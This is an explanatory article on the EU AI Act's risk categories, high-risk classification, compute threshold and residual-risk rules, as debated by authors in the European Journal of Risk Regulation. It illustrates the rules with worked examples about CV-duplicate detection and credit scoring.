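# The EU AI Act's Risk-Based Approach in the European Journal of Risk Regulation

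## What are the AI Act's risk categories, and what has the journal published on them?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, signed the final text in June 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The Act takes a risk-based approach, meaning that the greater the risk a use of AI poses, the stricter the duties on the companies and public bodies responsible for it. Legal scholars have debated since 2021 how well the text fits that description, and the European Journal of Risk Regulation has published a good part of the debate.

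The journal covers the regulation of risks to health, safety, privacy and the environment, from food and pharmaceuticals to finance and new technologies. Cambridge University Press, which owns and publishes the journal, describes it as a peer-reviewed, interdisciplinary quarterly (*About this journal*). In *The Birth of the European Journal of Risk Regulation*, Alemanno (2010) announced its launch in March 2010. The Cambridge page dates the journal from 2009, when the editors sent out their call for papers. Cambridge became the publisher only in 2017 (Alemanno 2017, *The Past, Present and Future of Risk Regulation*). The journal takes no position on the AI Act, and its contributors disagree with one another.

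### The four categories

Article 3 of the Act defines risk by combining how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A rare but grave harm and a frequent but milder one can therefore both be serious risks. The Act gives no formula for combining probability and severity, and no scale for either. Recital 5, in the preamble, includes physical, psychological, societal and economic harm. Some of these are harder to measure than others. An engineer can estimate how often a surgical robot will slip, but it is much harder to quantify the harm of losing a job interview because of a biased ranking.

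The legislators sorted uses of AI into four groups in advance, rather than leaving this to case-by-case calculation. The Commission draws the groups as a pyramid.

The highest risk category consists of the practices that Article 5 bans. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Outside narrow medical and safety exceptions, an employer may not use software that infers the mood of staff from their faces, and no company may sell it for that purpose. A breach carries the Act's highest fine, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The list has grown since the proposal, in which *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) counted four bans.

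The 2026 amendments added a ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. A general image generator stays lawful if its provider has reasonable and adequate measures against such output. Without those measures, the provider may not market the system if such output is foreseeable and reproducible.

One step down are high-risk systems, which companies may sell once they meet the Act's requirements. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs is a standard example. The duties fall mostly on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Smuha (2025), in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, lists them. The provider must:

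- run a risk-management system and control the quality of the data;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- inform deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work;
- provide for human oversight, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- register the system in an EU database.

Some deployers, notably public authorities and firms that score people's credit or price their life and health insurance, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. Article 9 governs how much risk may remain after these steps, and scholars disagree about how much it allows.

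For limited-risk systems, the Act requires only transparency. A company that runs a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of systems that generate synthetic images, audio, video or text must mark the output as artificial. The Parliament's research service calls this group "transparency risks", which describes the duty better.

All other AI systems are minimal risk, including spam filters, video games and most business software. They face almost no new requirements, but Article 4 obliges providers and deployers of any AI system to support AI literacy among their staff, a duty that the 2026 amendments softened but kept. Smuha writes that minimal-risk systems face no new requirements, which leaves out this duty, and that their providers may sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

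The categories depend more on how a technology is used than on the technology itself, and they can overlap. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools and classes it as high-risk elsewhere. Where it is lawful, deployers must also tell people it is being used on them.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fall outside the pyramid. They can perform many tasks, and developers can build them into many different systems. The 2021 proposal had no rules for them; legislators added a separate chapter after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Every provider must keep technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to the most advanced capabilities, must also evaluate their models,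 test them with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against intrusion. The Act classifies these models by their capabilities and the reach of their effects, regardless of how a particular customer uses them. A CV-sorting tool built on a general-purpose model is still a high-risk system, and the model's provider has separate duties.

### Two routes into the high-risk category

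Most of the Act's obligations depend on whether an AI system is classified as high-risk. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

The first route runs through existing product law. Annex I lists EU legislation on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if that legislation requires an outside body to check the product before sale. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. This route relies on product legislators' earlier decisions about which goods were too dangerous to be sold on the manufacturer's word alone.

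The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, narrowed this route. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Act largely no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. For the remaining product laws, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where it can limit particular AI Act duties because the product law already protects people at least as well.

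The second route is the list in Annex III, which names uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Most of these entries are not based on earlier product law. The legislators chose them because of what is at stake for the people affected. The Commission can amend the list by delegated act, which does not require a full legislative procedure. It reviewed the list in May 2026 and saw no immediate need for change, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an overview from a privacy think tank.

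A listed use can still escape the label. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, provided that it meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human assessment;
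- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that converts CVs into a uniform layout might be exempt from the high-risk category, but software that ranks applicants would not be. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider judges whether its system is exempt, and must document its reasoning, register the system and hand over the documentation if an authority asks. The Commission was required to issue guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026 and published a draft on 19 May.

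### A product-safety law for software

Smuha calls the Act "product safety legislation at heart", and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius traced much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 EU decision that set a common framework for marketing products. The Act's method has five steps, which a maker of CV-sorting software would go through in this order.

1. The legislators write the requirements in general terms. The training data must be sufficiently representative, for instance, but the Act contains no test for it.
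2. European standards bodies turn those terms into technical specifications at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes the reference to such a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard enjoys a presumption that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Nobody has to use the standard, but a provider that does not must show compliance some other way.
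3. The provider carries out a conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that the system meets the requirements. For most Annex III uses the provider does this alone. Some biometric systems, and the products on the Annex I route, need an outside body.
4. The provider affixes the CE marking, the same sign that toys and kettles carry, to indicate conformity. The system can then move freely across the EU.
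5. National market surveillance authorities check systems already on the market. They can investigate, demand corrections and have a system withdrawn.

Step 2 has delayed the rest. In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extension to August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, records one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

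The choice of method is linked to the choice of legal power. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it to, and they contain no general power to legislate for fundamental rights. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. In recital 3, the legislators justify using this power on the grounds that some member states had begun to explore AI rules of their own, and that diverging rules would split the market and leave companies unsure of the law. A second basis, Article 16 on data protection, supports only specific limits on police use of biometrics and of risk assessments of individuals. This approach was not unusual, as Alemanno had already described risk regulation in 2010 as arguably the most important part of the EU's internal-market law.

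Under Article 114, the Act's uniform rules remove barriers to trade partly by stopping member states from adding their own restrictions, unless the Act authorises them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius worried in 2021 that the proposal would block legitimate national AI policy in this way. Several of the journal's authors have also debated the broader question of whether a market instrument can protect rights at all.

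### What applies now

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for products. With standards late and many national authorities not yet in place, the Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, as Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, the Council followed on 29 June, and the amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the first deadline. The Parliament's research service gives the timetable that resulted:

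| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI-generated intimate and child abuse material; marking of synthetic content by certain systems already on the market |
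| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised test environment, in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I |

As of December 2026, the bans, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models apply, but the core of the high-risk regime does not yet. A high-risk system already on the market when those rules start to apply will be exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Claims in the journal about how the high-risk rules work are therefore predictions from the text, since nobody has yet had to follow them.

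### The articles

The journal covered EU policy on AI before the Act existed. In 2020 it published Veale's critique of the expert group that advised the Commission. Its first articles on the Act appeared in 2022, and a 2025 special issue on automated regulatory decisions examined the Act from the perspective of administrative law. Eight articles contain most of the debate on risk.

Three of them address the 2021 proposal, so their objections need checking against a final text with more bans and a whole chapter on general-purpose models:

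- Chamberlain (2022), in *The Risk-Based Approach of the European Union's Proposed Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, asks what tort law, the law of compensation for harm, can add to the proposal's way of handling risk.
- Schuett (2023), in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, asks what Article 9 would require providers to do.
- Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe’s proposed AI Act*, ask how much risk reduction is enough.

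The other five deal with the law as adopted:

- Novelli and co-authors (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, ask how the new EU bodies and the national authorities should divide the work of enforcement.
- Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, asks how far the Act earns its risk-based label; he considers the category of general-purpose models inconsistent with it.
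- Palmiotto (2025), in *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, asks how the protection of fundamental rights changed between the proposal and the final text.
- Rangone and Megale (2025), in *Risks Without Rights?*, ask how well the Act deals with AI in law and rule-making.
- Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, asks how strict each control should be, given how severe and how uncertain a risk is.

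## Do the Act's categories follow the actual risk?

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, argues that the Act's categories do not follow the actual risk in several important places. He agrees with the EU's choice of risk-based regulation but argues that the legislators did not carry it through, so the Act imposes heavy duties on some harmless software and almost none on some dangerous software. He also thinks the Commission can repair much of this without a new law.

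CCIA Europe, a trade body for technology companies, commissioned the study behind the article as an independent report, according to CCIA's *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024). Ebers acknowledges the support in the longer working-paper version and writes that the views reflect his own expertise. Technology companies would gain from lighter duties, so his arguments deserve a careful check, but the funding does not make them wrong.

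### Five tests for a risk-based law

Ebers starts from recital 26, in which the legislators promise to fit the rules to the intensity and scope of the risks, and from the treaty principle that EU law must not go further than its aims require. He borrows a list of four possible aims from the legal scholar Coglianese. A regulator can try to eliminate all risk, reduce it to an acceptable level, reduce it until the costs become unbearable, or balance risk reduction against cost. Ebers places the AI Act under the last of these and derives five features that such a law should have:

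- The legislators weigh risks against benefits, including what society loses when it does not use AI.
- The rules are neutral between technologies, so that systems with equivalent effects get equal treatment.
- Evidence and a clear method support the classification of risks.
- The burden on companies is proportionate to the risk of the particular use.
- Regulators can correct the law when the original assessment turns out to be wrong.

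His choice of aim matters because a legislator who only wanted to reduce risk to an acceptable level could reasonably leave benefits out of the classification. Scholars disagree about which aim the Act's risk-management duty pursues.

### Where Ebers finds the Act wanting

To illustrate that the Act does not weigh benefits against risks, Ebers uses the example of a medical device that is accurate but opaque, meaning nobody can fully explain how it reaches its results. He cites studies in which opaque systems such as deep neural networks were much more accurate than transparent, rule-based ones. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer may treat opacity as an acceptable risk if it can show that the benefits outweigh it. The AI Act applies to many of the same devices but has no matching provision, so Ebers considers it unclear whether a manufacturer may make the same trade-off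 under the Act.

The gap may be smaller than Ebers suggests. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently" transparent for deployers to interpret its output, and he himself reads that wording as flexible. The 2026 amendments also require the Commission to set limits on overlapping duties, which could help with medical devices.

Ebers's criticism of the evidence is harder to answer. When it prepared the proposal, the Commission conceded that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. It relied heavily on public consultations instead of studying particular uses itself. Ebers faults these consultations for closed questions, pre-suggested answers and inconsistent participation figures. Parliament and the Council then added bans and high-risk areas with little or no justification. Ebers concludes that the categories are a political compromise and "largely arbitrary".

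Calling the categories "arbitrary" goes too far, because legislators can have good reasons for listing a use without statistics on it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives some for recruitment: hiring is the main entry point to the labour market, and employers hold far more power and information than applicants. These are sensible reasons to worry about bad hiring software, but they don't show how often it does harm.

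More fundamentally, Ebers objects to closed lists. The legislators defined typical high-risk uses in advance, so a system's label depends on its sector and purpose rather than the harm it could do. Software that detects duplicates or improves the wording of a text can fall under Annex III, and its provider must then show that it qualifies for an exemption. Meanwhile, healthcare AI that is not legally a medical device can escape the high-risk rules even if it endangers patients.

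He adds that the Act does not apply to autonomous weapons and hardly applies to self-driving cars and aircraft. The legislators left military uses out because defence is mainly a national responsibility, and they left vehicles and aircraft to separate safety laws. These examples are weaker because neither decision implies that the risk is low.

Ebers thinks the Act's definition of AI covers almost all software, including deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Under Article 3, an AI system operates with "varying levels of autonomy", "may" adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. This definition sets no minimum level of autonomy and does not require adaptation. Because deterministic programs are easier to predict and control than machine learning, Ebers would put lighter duties on them.

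The Commission reads the definition more narrowly and does not consider a voting-advice questionnaire with fixed scoring to be an AI system. Ebers's proposal is also hard to reconcile with his neutrality test. A fixed formula that marks down every applicant with a career break excludes the same people as a trained model that has learned to do the same, and under his test the law should treat the two equally.

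### The compute threshold

General-purpose models have a different trigger. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

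Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. If the developer doubles both, the figure rises to 2.4 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. Ebers has three objections:

- Risk also depends on the context in which people use the model, its architecture and the quality of its training.
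- Models trained with less compute can be just as risky as larger ones, and can even outperform them.
- The number was a political choice. France and Germany lobbied to keep two start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below the threshold.

He also argues that "systemic" risk differs in kind from the risk the rest of the Act deals with, because it concerns effects on the whole market or society rather than the probability of a particular harm.

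The objections show that the threshold is crude, but it only creates a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can use other criteria to designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act. Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas most capability tests cannot be run until a model exists.

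### Ebers's remedies

Ebers proposes to fix the Act with powers it already contains. The Commission can issue guidelines on classification and on the high-risk requirements. Many of those requirements are open to interpretation, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and he thinks the Commission could use guidelines to interpret them less strictly for predictable systems. It can also amend Annex III, the conditions for exemption and the compute threshold by delegated act, but it can only interpret the definition of AI, not change it. Harmonised standards and codes of practice can fill in the technical detail. Ebers wants the Commission to weigh benefits as a separate criterion whenever it changes a category, and to publish its evidence and method.

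The Act already does part of this. Article 7(2) lists eleven criteria that the Commission must consider when it amends Annex III. They include the harm a use has already caused, how far people depend on the outcome, how easily someone can reverse it, and how large and likely the benefits are. Ebers replies that benefit should not be one factor among many in a risk analysis.

The criteria have no weights, and a use can be added only if its risk is at least equal to that of uses already on the list. If the legislators chose the original entries without good evidence, as Ebers argues, every later comparison rests on the same weak evidence. Removing a use is also difficult, since the Commission must find that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

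### An example: finding duplicate job applications

Ebers names duplicate detection as a harmless task that Annex III can cover. For example, a company might sell software that tells recruiters when the same person has applied twice for a job.

The company first has to determine whether the software is an AI system. A trained model that recognises when two differently worded CVs come from the same applicant probably is one, but a fixed rule that compares email addresses probably is not.

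Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI systems intended for recruitment or selection, including those that "analyse and filter job applications". The European Commission reads this phrase broadly, so a system does not have to both analyse and filter. The Commission even includes software that emails applicants a personalised acknowledgement of receipt, although it then exempts that software. The duplicate finder therefore very likely falls under point 4(a).

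The company can next turn to Article 6(3), which exempts narrow procedural tasks. Recital 53 lists detecting duplicates as an example. The closest case in the draft guidelines is software that marks exact duplicates among the attachments in a visa file. The Commission would exempt it as long as it does not rank, filter out or hide documents, judge how useful they are, or suggest next steps. By analogy, a tool that flags two applications as duplicates and leaves both visible to the recruiter should qualify. A tool that deletes one of them, or shows the recruiter only the version it rates more highly, might not. The company also cannot rely on the exemption if it builds the duplicate finder into a product that ranks candidates, because the Commission treats the combination as one system.

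Before selling the software, the company must write an assessment that covers:

- the intended purpose of the system;
- why it falls under Annex III;
- which exemption condition applies, and why;
- why the system does not profile people.

The provider must also register the system in the EU database, and a market surveillance authority can fine the provider for misclassifying the system to avoid the high-risk rules.

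The result would change if the software profiled applicants, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Matching two CVs to the same applicant uses personal data but does not obviously evaluate anyone. If the company added a feature that rated repeat applicants as careless or desperate, the software would be profiling them. It would then be subject to all the high-risk requirements, however narrow its task.

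The 2026 amendments postponed these steps to December 2027 but seem to have left them otherwise unchanged. The law firm briefing *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* (Kennedys) says that the Commission's proposal did not alter the categorisation of AI systems. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the eight Annex III areas keep the same obligations on risk management, data and human oversight under the adopted text. The draft guidelines already mention the new dates and still include both the written assessment and the registration.

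Ebers is right that the makers of harmless software bear the burden of proof. But for a simple tool, they need only write a short document and make a database entry, which is far less than the full high-risk regime requires.

### Uses that the lists leave out

Rangone and Megale (2025), in *Risks Without Rights?*, make the opposite complaint. They study AI in the making of laws and regulations and argue that the legislators largely overlooked it. They sort the uses by how close the software comes to the decision itself:

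| Group | Uses | What could go wrong | Safeguards proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core: part of the decision | Drafting laws and amendments; finding rules to repeal; sorting replies to public consultations | Drafting errors, floods of amendments, mistaken repeals, minority opinions that look like the majority | Human oversight by experts from different fields, transparency, explainability, public datasets |
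| Quasi-core: between decision and support | Grouping similar amendments; assessing the impact of a proposal | Overlooked amendments; forecasts that rely on past data and miss new risks | Transparency, public datasets |
| Ancillary: support only | Transcripts, translations, summaries | Less efficient institutions, but probably no direct effect on rights | Informing the public about the tools in use |

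Many of these tools are already in use. The city of Porto Alegre in Brazil approved an ordinance written with ChatGPT, the European Commission uses a system called Doris+ to analyse consultation replies, and Italy and Brazil use AI to group similarly worded amendments. If the grouping software treated two amendments as the same when their only difference was "may" in one and "shall" in the other, members of parliament could miss the difference between a power and a duty.

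The eighth area of Annex III includes "democratic processes", but its entries cover only courts, dispute-resolution bodies, and attempts to influence elections, referendums or voting. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission confirms this narrow scope by excluding software that monitors politicians' legislative proposals and amendments. Rangone and Megale point out that the rules on general-purpose models do not fill the gap. Those rules apply once a provider supplies a model commercially, so a parliament that builds its own tool might escape them. A ministry that publishes AI-written text does not have to label it if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

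Rangone and Megale doubt that the Commission could add these uses by delegated act, because it may only add uses within the existing eight areas and they understand "democratic processes" to mean voting and public participation. That reading is debatable, since a parliament's vote on amendments is a democratic process in the ordinary sense. They consider a redesign of the whole risk approach unrealistic so soon after the Act's adoption. They prefer Commission guidelines and voluntary codes of conduct, and suggest that the Inter-Parliamentary Union could help write the codes for parliaments. National rules are their second choice, because protection would differ between countries. However, a parliament or ministry can decline to take part in voluntary measures.

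They document the use of many tools but describe the harm mostly as something that might happen, so Ebers's evidence test could well keep these uses off the list. The two articles agree that the legislators should have assessed risks case by case, but they would move the boundaries of the high-risk category in opposite directions.

### The case for fixed lists

The main argument for a list is legal certainty. A company planning to sell CV-ranking software can check Annex III and know, before writing any code, that the product will be high-risk. If each provider had to estimate the risk of its own system, the classification would depend on the party that profits from a low estimate. Two companies with nearly identical products could reach different answers, and a rejected applicant would have little chance of finding out which was right.

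Article 6(3) allows some case-by-case judgement, but only to remove harmless systems from the high-risk category, not to add dangerous systems that the Act doesn't list. It therefore addresses part of Ebers's criticism but none of Rangone and Megale's.

### What the 2026 draft guidelines settle

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which the Commission takes from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself make a listed use less than high-risk, and neither does a disclaimer. If a company markets a general-purpose assistant for all kinds of tasks without consistently excluding high-risk ones, the Commission will treat it as high-risk. This could affect many widely sold products. Under the draft, providers also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into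 modules or into several AI agents that work together.

The European Commission's draft also clarifies that a system that meets one of the four conditions for exemption needs no separate risk assessment, even though Article 6(3) refers to systems that pose no significant risk of harm. Providers must, however, interpret the conditions narrowly. There is still no method for calculating risk at the classification stage. Providers compare the system's task with a list of uses and then with four descriptions of exempt tasks, without estimating the probability or severity of harm.

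The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft, according to their service-desk page, with a consultation open until 23 July 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* found no formal timetable. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

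### More time, same design

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks legislators wasted a chance to address these criticisms when they amended the Act in 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 1 September 2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the Act's problems come from its design, not its deadlines. Standards are unfinished, and she doubts that one standard can suit healthcare, policing and education alike. Few outside bodies are qualified to assess products under several laws at once. She also criticises the compute threshold, arguing that only a few leading developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses it. That is less of a problem than it sounds, because a developer far below the threshold does not need a precise count of the compute it used.

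The word "cosmetic" is a fair description of the amendments to Annex III, which changed the date but apparently not the method of classification. It is less fair for products, where legislators narrowed the high-risk category itself. Raposo herself praises the new ban on AI-generated intimate images for closing a real gap.

Civil-society groups also attacked these amendments. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which presents a joint analysis by several European organisations, criticises the Commission for reopening the law to deregulate before important safeguards had started to apply. Although Raposo wants a law that is easier on innovation and AlgorithmWatch wants the original safeguards enforced, both fault the slow work on standards, one of the tools Ebers was counting on to repair the Act.

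## How much risk may a high-risk system still carry?

Testing and redesign cannot remove every risk from a CV filter or a credit-scoring model. Under Article 9(5), the residual risk, which remains after the provider has taken protective measures, must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act does not define "acceptable". Most providers of Annex III systems check their own compliance, so they are the first to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

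The 2026 amendments postponed this duty but did not change its content. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page marks no part of the article as changed.

### The steps of the process

Schuett's *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) interprets the article paragraph by paragraph. He worked from the 2021 proposal, but the basic process survived. In his view, Article 9 is a backstop. The other requirements, such as those on data and human oversight, deal with many risks, and Article 9 makes the provider find and reduce the ones that are left. The provider works through three steps:

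1. Identify the risks. Schuett counts a risk as known if the harm has happened before or is certain to happen, and if the provider could have learned of it with reasonable effort. An entry in a public incident database is enough. A risk is foreseeable if the harm has not happened yet but someone could already identify it. The greater the potential impact, the harder he thinks a provider must look.
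2. Estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. This includes foreseeable misuse. Teichmann gives the example of a busy doctor who relies too heavily on a diagnostic tool's suggestions.
3. Reduce the risks that are not acceptable, first by changing the design, then by adding safeguards, and finally by informing and training the people who use the system. If a language model produces abusive text, the provider could retrain it, then filter its output, then warn deployers about what still gets through.

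The provider then returns to step 2. If nothing reduces the risk to an acceptable level, Schuett concludes that development and deployment must stop. He considers two rounds the minimum, one during development and one before release.

The provider must also test the system before sale, against metrics and thresholds suited to its purpose. The 2021 draft called these metrics "preliminarily defined", which Schuett took as a sign that providers might have to revise them. The adopted wording is "prior defined", which makes it harder for a provider to test the system first and then choose a metric on which it scores well.

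Step 2 is the difficult one. Schuett thinks providers must weigh risks against benefits, and that they cannot simply apply their own appetite for risk, because the Act protects other people. Beyond that, he finds no guidance on how fair a system must be, or on what to do when making it fairer means giving up some privacy, and he calls urgently for more.

He also proposed three changes to the article. The first was a passage on how a company should organise its risk management internally. Article 17 partly covers this by requiring a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. The second was a duty to check whether the risk management works, for instance through internal audit. The adopted text requires "regular systematic review" but no audit. The third was a clarification that the duty concerns individual, collective and societal risks, not just those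 to the provider. Legislators partly did this by naming health, safety and fundamental rights. Parliament had also wanted to name democracy, the rule of law and the environment, but the final article leaves them out.

A provider that ignores Article 9 risks a fine. The draft capped fines at €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, and the adopted Act caps them at €15 million or 3 per cent. Schuett expected actual fines to be much lower, as they are under EU data protection law. Customers might also sue for breach of contract, and a fined company might try to recover the money from the manager responsible. In some member states, whether an injured outsider can claim compensation depends on whether Article 9 is meant to protect individuals or only the public in general. Schuett left that question open.

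### Where "as far as possible" came from

The 2021 draft was stricter about step 3, requiring providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino call this rule AFAP and trace it to EU medical-device law, whose wording the draft closely follows.

The draft AI Act left out a definition found in the Medical Devices Regulation, though, under which reducing risks as far as possible means reducing them "without adversely affecting the benefit–risk ratio". An electrosurgical unit, for example, would be less dangerous at lower power, but below a certain level it would not work. Under the definition, the manufacturer does not have to reduce the power that far. Fraser and Bello y Villarino could not establish why the draft lacked the definition. They took the omission to mean that providers should reduce risk even where this makes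 the system less useful.

An omission alone is weak evidence of what the Commission intended, but there is better evidence of its position on cost. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, had treated AFAP ("as far as possible") as much the same as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Under ALARP, a manufacturer may skip a safety measure only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Commission objected to this in 2010. The European edition of the standard then made clear that manufacturers had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations".

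The bodies that certify medical devices reported that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to continue analysing costs but to keep the analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino rely on a paper from an industry group and a few trade publications for this account. These sources show that the rule caused confusion and some evasion, but not how common the evasion was or whether devices became safer.

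### Why they call the rule unworkable

A provider can always add another safeguard, run another test or hire another reviewer. It has to stop at some point, but a narrow AFAP rule gives it no lawful reason to do so. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expect providers to stop because of cost anyway and to hide that reason, which is a poor basis for trust in AI.

In medical-device law, the practical solution has been to let manufacturers offer their use of "state-of-the-art" measures as evidence that they have reduced risk as far as possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino find the Commission's definition of "state of the art" close to circular, because it is unclear whether standards have to follow the state of the art or determine it. In practice, they think, the term means something like good practice in the industry.

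That would give the largest companies a lot of influence. In January 2023, the New York Times reported that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted from AI to avoid falling behind OpenAI. Google's earlier caution may have been excessive, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino concede, but its reason for changing course was commercial. If other providers took their idea of good practice from Google, its commercial decision would also lower the level of safety the law expects.

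Standards bodies are the other source of the state of the art. Because of the presumption of compliance, whoever writes the harmonised standard on risk management could in effect decide how much risk the public has to accept. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that these bodies are suited to the task. The bodies draw their members mainly from the technology industry, have little experience with human rights and make few arrangements for outsiders to take part. Civil-society groups often lack the money to attend, and some do not qualify for membership.

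### What "reasonable" would mean

Fraser and Bello y Villarino want to replace AFAP with a test of reasonableness, which they take from the law of negligence. When common-law courts decide whether someone was careless, they consider four factors:

- how likely the harm was;
- how severe it would be;
- what the precaution would have cost;
- how far the precaution would have made the activity less useful.

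Speed limits illustrate the last factor. A limit of five kilometres per hour would prevent most road deaths, but it would also make cars nearly useless. Courts rarely put figures on the four factors and instead look for an obvious disproportion between the precaution and the risk. French and German legal writers discuss the same factors, so the test would not be foreign to continental lawyers.

The test can also rule out a system whose provider has taken every feasible precaution, if the system remains too dangerous for the little good it does. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would keep such a system off the market, whereas under an AFAP rule alone, the provider might argue that it had done all it could.

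They saw this approach in the amendments that Parliament adopted in June 2023, which would have required that residual risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". They proposed ALARP instead, which they thought might work as well or better. Risk managers already know it and understand that it favours safety over savings. Some regulators also apply it on a sliding scale, so that the greater the risk, the more disproportionate the cost of reducing it must be before a company is excused from doing so. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this suits AI, where some of the worst harms are very unlikely.

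### An example: wrongful loan refusals

Suppose a company sells credit-scoring software to banks. It could add a control, such as an expert review of borderline cases, that costs €300,000 a year and prevents 10 wrongful refusals a year. Each refusal does €5,000 of harm to the applicant. These numbers are invented.

The benefit of the control is 10 × €5,000 = €50,000 a year, so it costs six times as much as the harm it prevents. Whether the company must introduce it depends on the rule:

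| Rule | Most the company must spend | Is the control required? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AFAP | No limit | Yes |
| Plain cost-benefit | €50,000 | No |
| ALARP, if "gross disproportion" starts at 3 times the benefit | €150,000 | No |
| ALARP, if it starts at 10 times the benefit | €500,000 | Yes |

ALARP therefore cannot determine whether the control is required until someone has chosen the multiple. The result depends just as much on the value assigned to the harm. If a wrongful refusal does €12,000 of harm instead of €5,000, because the applicant loses a home purchase, the benefit rises to €120,000 and the control is required even at a multiple of three. A company that wanted to avoid the expense could argue for a lower estimate of the harm.

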